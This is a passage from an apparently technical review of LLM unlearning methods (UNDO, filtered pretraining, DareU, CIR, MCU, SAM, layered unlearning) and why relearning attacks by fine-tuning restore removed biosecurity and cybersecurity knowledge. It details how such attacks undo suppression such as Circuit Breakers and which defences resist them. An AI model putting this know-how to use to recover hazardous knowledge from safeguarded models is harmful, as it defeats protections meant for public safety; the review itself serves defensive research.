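$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the weights undamaged, and setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all trace of the old weights. The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$ in the tests. Distillation continued until the copy regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or had been trained on the pre-training data once.

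Lee and colleagues scored robustness against the reference. A model that resisted relearning no better than plain unlearning scored 0, and one that matched the reference scored 1. If an attack brought the plain unlearned model to 58%, the UNDO model to 40% and the reference to 35%, UNDO's score would be 18/23, or 0.78. Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the number of training steps needed to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference using 60–80% as much computation as retraining on filtered data. Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

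Even 60% of a pre-training run is a lot of computation for a large model, and the results were weaker when the researchers could not do that much. For WMDP they used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and distilled on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ made the unlearned models more resistant, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points. Taking that loss into account, UNDO did about as well as other methods. Distilling on so few tokens could not repair the damage from higher values of $\alpha$. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, while the distilled copy scored 37% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and 25%, or chance, at $\alpha = 0.6$. Lee and colleagues also had no version of Gemma-2-2B trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't place these results on the scale from 0 to 1.

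### Pretraining on filtered data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built reference models of a more realistic size. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to make up for the removed documents, which avoids the mismatch in Lee and colleagues' language experiments.

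The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a final training phase. A milder version passed the suspect documents in the final phase to a classifier and removed only about 5% of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability on their benchmarks.

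O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biosecurity forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted these attacks substantially, by their estimate more than ten times better than earlier defences. One of those defences was Circuit Breakers, applied to the model trained on unfiltered data. Before any attack, the model with Circuit Breakers scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions about biological threats. An evaluator who looked only at those scores would have concluded that it knew less than models that had never seen most of the material, when its knowledge had only been suppressed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to reveal the difference, because it quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

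A model can score 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested the model on 1,076 questions without showing it the options.

These results have several limits:

- The unfiltered model only just passed 50% on the standard biosecurity questions, so the experiments don't show how well filtering would work for a more capable model.
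- O'Brien and colleagues reported the average of four fine-tuning runs, two with LoRA and two that trained all the weights, rather than the strongest run.
- They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large number, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think that good training text is harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.
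- Filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Filtered models from other researchers did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Other evaluators can use the released models as a matched set, applying a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model and using a filtered one as the reference. The match isn't perfect. The blocklist also removed some harmless biology, which could slow the filtered model's learning and make the excess recovery look larger than it is. Any hazardous documents the filter missed would make it look smaller.

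### DareU's comparison with retraining

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes DareU, an unlearning method that did better under relearning than several older methods but worse than retraining without the forget set. DareU first trains a small classifier to recognise which data owner's material an answer resembles. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the main model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the owners who asked for deletion. Because the method aims for ordinary answers that contain nothing from the forget set, it should be less likely than gradient ascent to produce gibberish.

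Their relearning test used Llama-2-7B and TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, with 400 of its 4,000 questions as the forget set. They measured ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that a reply reproduces in the same order. These are the scores on the forget set before relearning:

| Model | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 |
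| DareU | 0.407 |
| NPO | 0.286 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 0.028 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 |

The retrained model scored 0.381 because it wrote plausible sentences in the right style. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the forget set and plotted how much its score rose. DareU's score rose more slowly than those of NPO, gradient ascent and the "I don't know" model, but faster than the retrained model's.

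The plot sets every model's starting score to zero, which makes the comparison with the older methods hard to interpret. The gradient-ascent model produced only gibberish before relearning, so its score could rise steeply once it started writing sentences again, whether or not it remembered any facts. DareU and the retrained model started only 0.026 apart, so the comparison between them is fairer. DareU did worse, so some of the forgotten material probably survived in its weights.

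### Working without a reference model

Without a reference, the evaluator can only put limits on the excess recovery. In the invented example, the unlearned copy reached 52% and the original 60%. The excess recovery would be 77% (27/35) if a reference would have stayed at chance (25%), and zero if a reference would also have reached 52%. The relearning gap of 27 points is compatible with either. The reference matters much less when the training text can't teach the tested answers, as in a sound test on separate facts, because it should then stay near chance.

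A developer who can't retrain a large model can train a small original and a small reference, then test the unlearning method on that pair. Lee and colleagues needed two to three days on at most four processors to pretrain theirs. The result may not carry over to the model the developer wants to release, which may store the material differently or learn faster. A small model may also know too little to be worth testing, as with the two smallest MUDMAN models on WMDP. A small pair is therefore better suited to testing the unlearning of a language or a type of arithmetic than of hazardous knowledge.

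Planted facts let the evaluator use the full-sized model. The evaluator saves a copy of the model, fine-tunes the model on invented facts and then unlearns them. The saved copy serves as a reference with the same size and nearly the same general ability, and it needs no extra training. If the fine-tuning data also include facts that the model should keep, the evaluator has to repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set, as Lu and colleagues did. This took about 20 minutes for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, compared with about 8 minutes for DareU.

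The drawback is that unlearning can look more durable on facts taught by fine-tuning than on facts from pre-training, as Deeb and Roger found with their invented birthdays. Success on planted facts is therefore weak evidence that a method would remove knowledge from pre-training, though a method that fails on planted facts is unlikely to do better on pre-training knowledge.

Planted facts also allow a comparison within a single model. The evaluator invents 400 birthdays at random, plants and then unlearns 200 of them, and holds back the other 200. The evaluator then trains two copies of the unlearned model for the same number of steps, one on each group. If the first copy can recall 70% of its birthdays and the second 30%, the first had a head start. General damage to the model can't explain the difference, because both copies began with the same weights. The comparison can still miss surviving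 knowledge if unlearning made the planted birthdays in particular harder to relearn.

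## Why removed knowledge returns, and which methods slow it

Comparison with a reference model can show that forgotten material survived in the weights, but not what survived or why training brings it back. Shankar and colleagues give a general reason in their survey: gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and this leaves most of the model's internal representations intact. The dormant-circuit hypothesis behind MUDMAN is one account of what happens along that path. Five other accounts date from 2025 and 2026, and none of their remedies involves training an adversary copy for many steps.

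### Shared features that relearning repairs

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that most unlearning is too broad. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the fact, but also by losing the concept of a capital or the knowledge of what kind of word should follow "is". Many other facts depend on these general features, so training on those facts repairs the features and brings back the forgotten fact too.

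This could happen because of how a training step updates the weights. Each MLP weight matrix multiplies the incoming activations $a$, and backpropagation computes a gradient $g$ for the matrix's output. The update to the matrix is proportional to $g a^\top$, so it changes the output for a second fact, with activations $a'$, in proportion to the dot product $a \cdot a'$.

In an invented case with a single output neuron, the Paris fact has activations $(10, 1, 0)$ and the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain has $(10, 0, 1)$. Unlearning Paris with a step size of 1 subtracts $(10, 1, 0)$ from the neuron's weights, which lowers the Paris score by 101 and the Madrid score by 100. Training on Madrid until its score recovers then raises the Paris score by about 99, although the training text never mentions Paris. If the developer removes the shared first coordinate from the unlearning update,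 only $(0, 1, 0)$ remains. The Paris score then falls by just 1, so the developer needs a larger step, but the Madrid score doesn't change, so there is no drop for training on Madrid to reverse.

Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates for different facts in Llama-3.2-1B to measure how much unlearning one fact affects others. By this measure, unlearning the Paris fact affects the Madrid fact 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself, and chemistry facts about 10% as strongly. The figure was 54% for the German version of the Paris fact, 16% for the Russian and 4% for the Portuguese, so a developer may have to unlearn a fact separately in each language.

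Their remedy, CIR, removes the common part of every update:

1. Run the forget set through the model and save the activations that enter each trained MLP matrix and the gradients that arrive at its output.
2. At the end of the epoch, find the average activation and the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Do the same for the gradients.
3. In the next epoch, subtract from each activation its part along the average and the first 24 components, and from each gradient its part along the average and the first 36.
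4. Multiply what remains of the two to form the weight update.
5. Optionally train on a batch from the retain set, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every epoch.

The published algorithm takes all its activations and gradients from the main model and never forks an adversary. MUDMAN's Disruption Masking has a similar aim but filters individual weights. In a trial on the Paris fact, filtering whole rows and columns of a matrix cut the ratio of unwanted to wanted change from 33% to 5%, which led Sondej and Yang to filter activations and gradients instead.

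They paired CIR with MLP Breaking, a loss that lowers the dot product between each MLP block's current and original outputs until it reaches zero. Losses on the model's final output worked less well. The best of these stopped the model from recalling a harmful answer but not from recognising it among four options. With MLP Breaking, unlearning 112 biosecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B took about four minutes on one A100 GPU.

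### Does disruption predict recovery?

The main evidence for this explanation comes from 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP's cybersecurity questions, each followed by the same relearning attack. Sondej and Yang split every run at the point where the retain loss rose more than 0.1% above its starting value. Relearning raised accuracy again, but never above its level at that point. For example, if a run had lowered accuracy to 35% by that point and to 26% by the end, relearning would bring it back to at most 35%.

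The 0.1% threshold was chosen by trial and error as the highest at which the pattern held, so it is not an independent prediction. All 50 runs used variants of CIR, with different losses, learning rates and numbers of removed components, so other methods may behave differently. The disruptive phase also always came second, and late unlearning may be easier to reverse for reasons other than disruption. This experiment can't separate the effects of disruption and timing.

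To compare CIR with older methods, Sondej and Yang stopped it when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, neither GradDiff nor Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by more than one point, so the researchers raised the limit for both to 3% and retuned them. They report that CIR then reduced post-relearning accuracy 80 times more than the best baseline on biosecurity and 30 times more on cybersecurity.

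The looser limit let the baselines unlearn more, but by the researchers' own theory, that extra unlearning doesn't last. The large multiples are also weak evidence about CIR. The original model scores about 64% on these biosecurity questions, so a drop to chance is 39 points. A baseline that did one-eightieth as well lowered accuracy by half a point, which is too little to measure reliably on 112 questions or fewer.

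A smaller experiment in the same paper, run to find the best layers, set the limit at 0.5% for every method and used no retain training. On layers 6–12, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss. Adding CIR to the same loss lowered it to 43.7%, and replacing that loss with MLP Breaking lowered it to 37.4%. This experiment is much better evidence that the projection itself helps.

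Other results show that a disrupted model can still keep its unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied RMU with CIR to Deeb and Roger's Years dataset and let the loss on Wikipedia text rise by about 10%, a hundred times the limit for CIR. Relearning raised accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%, while the original model scored 68.4%. Without CIR, relearning raised the RMU model's accuracy from 33.0% to 64.3%. Both models scored about 57% on MMLU, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. What CIR removes from the update seems to matter more here than the total amount of disruption.

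BLADE, by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to disruption, since its inner loop repairs performance on the retain set. It scores well before relearning but worse afterwards. The shared-feature explanation would predict this for a method that does damage and then repairs it, though a single method can't confirm the explanation.

### Common and rare directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Zeguan Xiao and colleagues) measured where unlearning changes a model's activations and which of those changes relearning reverses, using the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on the forget set. The first few components (the dominant ones) accounted for most of the variation, and each of the thousands of others (the minor ones) accounted for very little. Unlearning mainly changed activations along the dominant components, and relearning often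 reversed over 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with LoRA.

Their theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$ as approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5% along the second. But an attack 100 times longer would also reverse 99% along the second, so the formula explains slow recovery and gives no permanent protection.

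Xiao and colleagues add a second argument for why even a long attack may fail. Different examples tend to agree along dominant components, so their gradients add up there, but the gradients cancel out along minor components, where each example has its own pattern. Training on some facts therefore can't restore what the model stored about related ones. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who already has the forgotten facts. Both arguments treat the model as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes to the weights.

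Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this idea to the loss. It removes the average activation and the top components before computing the unlearning loss, so only changes along the remaining components can lower the loss. CIR filters the weight update instead, so a developer can use both.

Without CIR, MCU lowered post-relearning accuracy by 0.7 to 3.8 points in five of six comparisons and by 9.4 points in the sixth. When added to CIR, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 8.5 points. If the choice of components in the loss were the whole explanation, MCU should have had a larger effect without CIR. It probably didn't because a weight update also depends on the activations entering the matrix, which MCU does not filter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the update may not stay within the minor components.

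Their best evidence is a control experiment in which they started from MLP Breaking with CIR and removed either the top components, the same number from further down the list, or the same number of random directions. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. The last two are about the same as with no removal (37.2%), so the benefit comes from avoiding the dominant components in particular. On biosecurity the order was the same, but the differences were about three points.

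Some details fit the theory less well. Removing the top components but not the average raised post-relearning accuracy on biosecurity from 29.7% to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU. The researchers also chose the number of components by looking for low accuracy after relearning, so the relearning attack was not a fully independent test of the method.

Xiao and colleagues tried a second attack designed for MCU, in which the attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy reached 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biosecurity. They describe this attacker as strictly stronger, but on cybersecurity the ordinary attack had recovered more. The result is a useful check on the theory, but it is little evidence about security because an attacker who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one.

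### Sharp minima

Unlearning can also fail because it leaves the weights at a point where a small move undoes it. The region of low unlearning loss is then a narrow valley, or sharp minimum, and relearning only has to climb out. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a wider valley by minimising the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} U(\theta + \epsilon)$$

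The usual approximation for the worst small change is $\epsilon = \rho\, \nabla U / \lVert \nabla U \rVert$. The developer computes one gradient to find this change, then computes a second gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

When the unlearning loss is the negative of the ordinary loss, the worst change to the weights is a step that lowers the ordinary loss on the forget set. SAM then amounts to copying the model at every update and training the copy as an adversary for one step of fixed length $\rho$. Its weakness is that this inner loop is very short, and an attacker can move the weights much further than $\rho$.

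SAM's effectiveness also depends on the choice of loss. In the earlier two-weight model, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the unlearning loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$ has zero gradient, so the approximation gives no direction to guard against, even though raising $a$ would restore the fact. The negative of the relearning loss has gradient $(1, 0)$, so SAM detects the danger of raising $a$, as the adversary copy did.

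SAM needs less computation per update than TAR because it takes two gradients on the forget set, while one TAR round trains its adversary for 64 steps. This only counts steps. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total computation and attack the resulting models in the same way.

Fan and colleagues proposed SAM for this purpose in 2025, and Xiao and colleagues tested it alongside MCU. The table gives post-relearning accuracy in percent on Llama-3.1-8B:

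| Forget set and method | Neither | With SAM | With MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU and CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 49.8 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Biosecurity, RMU and CIR | 47.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |
| Biosecurity, MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
| Biosecurity, MLP Breaking and CIR | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 |
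| Years, RMU | 64.3 | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| Years, RMU and CIR | 37.4 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| Years, MLP Breaking and CIR | 39.4 | 36.9 | 30.9 |

The table omits MLP Breaking without CIR on two datasets because the paper prints exactly the same five SAM results for cybersecurity and Years, which suggests a copying error.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM helps only to a limited extent and inconsistently. MCU is more consistent, scoring lower than the base method in all ten rows, while SAM does so in eight. But SAM beats MCU in four rows, by more than five points in two of them. SAM also produced the lowest score on cybersecurity, 28.5%, with no drop on MMLU, and that run is missing from the paper's main results. SAM helped little when the unlearning loss was computed on the model's output, as in gradient ascent and NPO. With those methods, relearning brought accuracy on both WMDP subjects to within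 about two points of the original.

Sharpness is closely related to the two earlier explanations. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues approximate the curvature of the relearning loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. For a change to one weight matrix, their approximation is the product of how much the incoming activations vary in the direction of that change and how much the output gradients do. Relearning reverses changes quickly where the curvature is high. CIR removes the directions in which activations and gradients vary most, so the unlearning happens where curvature is low. This explanation assumes that the forget set and the attacker's text share the same main directions, which should roughly hold if the attacker trains on other facts from the same field.

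### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved the weights of their image classifiers, to try to explain why the classifiers came to recognize forgotten airplanes again. The methods that failed worst were SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling, which gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every step. All three left the weights close to their original values. Methods that train on the retain set while shrinking the weights moved them further and resisted relearning better.

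The second measure was the model's accuracy at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. On the line to a classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures, accuracy collapsed and then recovered, even though both models had started from the same random weights. Accuracy followed a similar pattern for the methods that better resisted relearning but not for SCRUB, which suggests that SCRUB's weights had stayed in the same low-loss region as the original model's.

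They turned the two measures into three remedies:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights directly, while keeping the retain loss low.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, to create a barrier.

The attack lasted ten epochs and used the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the 500 forgotten pictures. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted it significantly better than earlier methods. CBFT did worse. It created the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that the distance the weights move predicts resistance better than a barrier does. However, CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

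Applying TAR after other unlearning methods added no resistance to relearning. TAR also took about nine hours per model, compared with two and a half for most of the other methods. The test used a small classifier that had to forget 500 pictures, which is very different from making a chatbot forget a subject, so the result doesn't overturn TAR's results on language models. It does show that training against simulated attacks can fail where adding noise works.

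The most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The remedies may also need careful tuning. On a classifier with about twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers reused their old settings. The appendix that reports this also lists the method among the robust ones, so the method's result on the larger model is unclear.

Distance from the original weights can't be the whole reason a model resists relearning. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Reordering the neurons in every layer this way can move the weights very far from the original ones, yet the model relearns just as fast. Distance must therefore be a sign of something else, such as how much of the original solution the noise destroyed. In Lee and colleagues' UNDO method, too, resistance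 rose with the amount of damage.

One result favours the idea that the original training pictures pull the weights back towards where that training left them. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new pictures of the same kinds, the model relearned the forgotten airplanes less completely. If relearning only repaired general features, new pictures should work about as well as old ones. But the retain set is about five times as large as the new set, which may explain part of the difference.

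### Separate inhibitors

Unlearning may leave the knowledge untouched and add a mechanism that blocks it. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call such a mechanism an inhibitor. If one inhibitor blocks the whole forget set, training on any part of the set switches the inhibitor off and all the blocked knowledge returns. Their method is meant to create several inhibitors that cover different parts of the set.

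The developer divides the forget set into folds, for example A, B and C, and unlearns in stages:

1. Unlearn A, with B and C added to the retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B, with C still in the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

In the first stage the model has to block A without blocking B or C, so the inhibitor must be specific to A. The later stages may add inhibitors that cover A and B together, and later ones that cover all three folds. Relearning B switches off the inhibitors that affect B, but the first one doesn't, so it stays in place and A remains blocked. Whether B is protected from an attacker who relearns A depends on the underlying unlearning method. If the second stage adds an inhibitor that covers both A and B, relearning A switches it off and B returns, but if the inhibitor is specific to B, B stays blocked.

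In a small classification task, layered unlearning protected A but not B. Relearning B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A raised accuracy on B to 93% after ordinary unlearning and 96% after layered unlearning.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B and WMDP, accepting models that had lost up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain set. They relearned each fold with either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text and measured accuracy on the others. These are the results for RMU, in percent:

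| Relearned fold | Tested fold | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |

Layered RMU does better than plain RMU whenever the attacker has a later fold and wants an earlier one, but it usually does worse when the attacker has an earlier fold. When the attacker trains on questions, the average over the six rows is 42.5% for plain RMU and 38.5% for layered RMU. When the attacker trains on text, most of this advantage disappears, with averages of 47.3% and 46.5%.

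The results were more consistent with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Its layered version lowered the average by about nine points against both questions and text, and the protection worked to some degree in both directions. Qian and colleagues describe SimNPO's gain as weaker than RMU's, but by these averages it is larger.

A developer who uses layered RMU should put the most dangerous material in the first fold and the material that attackers can most easily find in the last. An attacker with samples from every fold can still switch off every inhibitor. The method becomes harder to tune as the number of folds grows, because the model has to distinguish every pair of folds, and ten folds make 45 pairs. Its designers say that even when the method works, it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

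The experiments on language models did not locate any inhibitors. In a one-layer model trained on sequences of three symbols, Qian and colleagues swapped parts between an ordinary unlearned model and one that had undergone layered unlearning, and found that resistance to relearning depended mostly on the attention weights. They did not establish how attention produces this resistance.

### Telling the explanations apart

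All five explanations predict that training on part of the forget set, or on related facts, can restore the rest, so this kind of recovery isn't evidence for one explanation over another. Comparing the remedies' published scores wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because the attacks differ too much. Sondej and Yang trained for 100 epochs on separate facts, Siddiqui and colleagues for ten epochs on pictures, and Qian and colleagues on whole folds of the forget set.

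The first three explanations largely describe the same thing. Features that many facts share appear as dominant components, and changes along dominant components tend to have high curvature. The explanations differ for directions where activations vary a lot but output gradients vary little, which are dominant but have low curvature. A researcher could confine unlearning to these directions and then attack the model. Variation in activations would be the better explanation if the knowledge returned quickly, and curvature would be if it returned slowly.

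The distance explanation makes a different prediction about small, precise changes. An experiment could compare four versions of one model, all with the same accuracy on the forget set and the same disruption before relearning:

| Direction of the change | Distance moved | If direction matters | If distance matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Short | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns |
| Dominant | Long | Knowledge returns | Knowledge stays lost |
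| Minor | Short | Knowledge stays lost | Knowledge returns |
| Minor | Long | Knowledge stays lost | Knowledge stays lost |

The second and third versions would distinguish between the two. Making them would take some care because a long move along dominant components is likely to damage the model, and the researcher would have to repair the damage without undoing the move.

Layered unlearning is harder to interpret, because shared features could produce the same one-way pattern as inhibitors. While the model unlearns A, it has to retain B and C, so the update can't damage features that A shares with them. What the model loses about A must therefore be specific to A, and training on B can't restore it. When the model later unlearns C, it has no fold left to retain, so the update can damage features that all three folds share, and training on A can repair those. On this reading, layered unlearning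 is selective for much the same reason as CIR.

Linear probes could distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher would train them to detect general concepts, such as whether a passage describes a virus or a bacterium, in the activations of a model that has unlearned biosecurity facts. If unlearning damages shared features, the probes should do badly after unlearning and recover when the model relearns. If unlearning adds an inhibitor, the probes should do well throughout, and only the path from the concepts to the answer should change. RMU would be a poor choice for this test because it scrambles the activations directly. SimNPO acts on the output, so either mechanism could occur.

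The 50-run disruption experiment also needs a version in which the disruptive phase doesn't come last. A researcher could unlearn half the facts with a disruptive method, repair the model on the retain set, and then unlearn the other half with CIR while keeping the retain loss almost constant. If disruption makes unlearning reversible, a relearning attack on separate facts should restore the first half but not the second. If late unlearning is easier to undo, the second half should return first.
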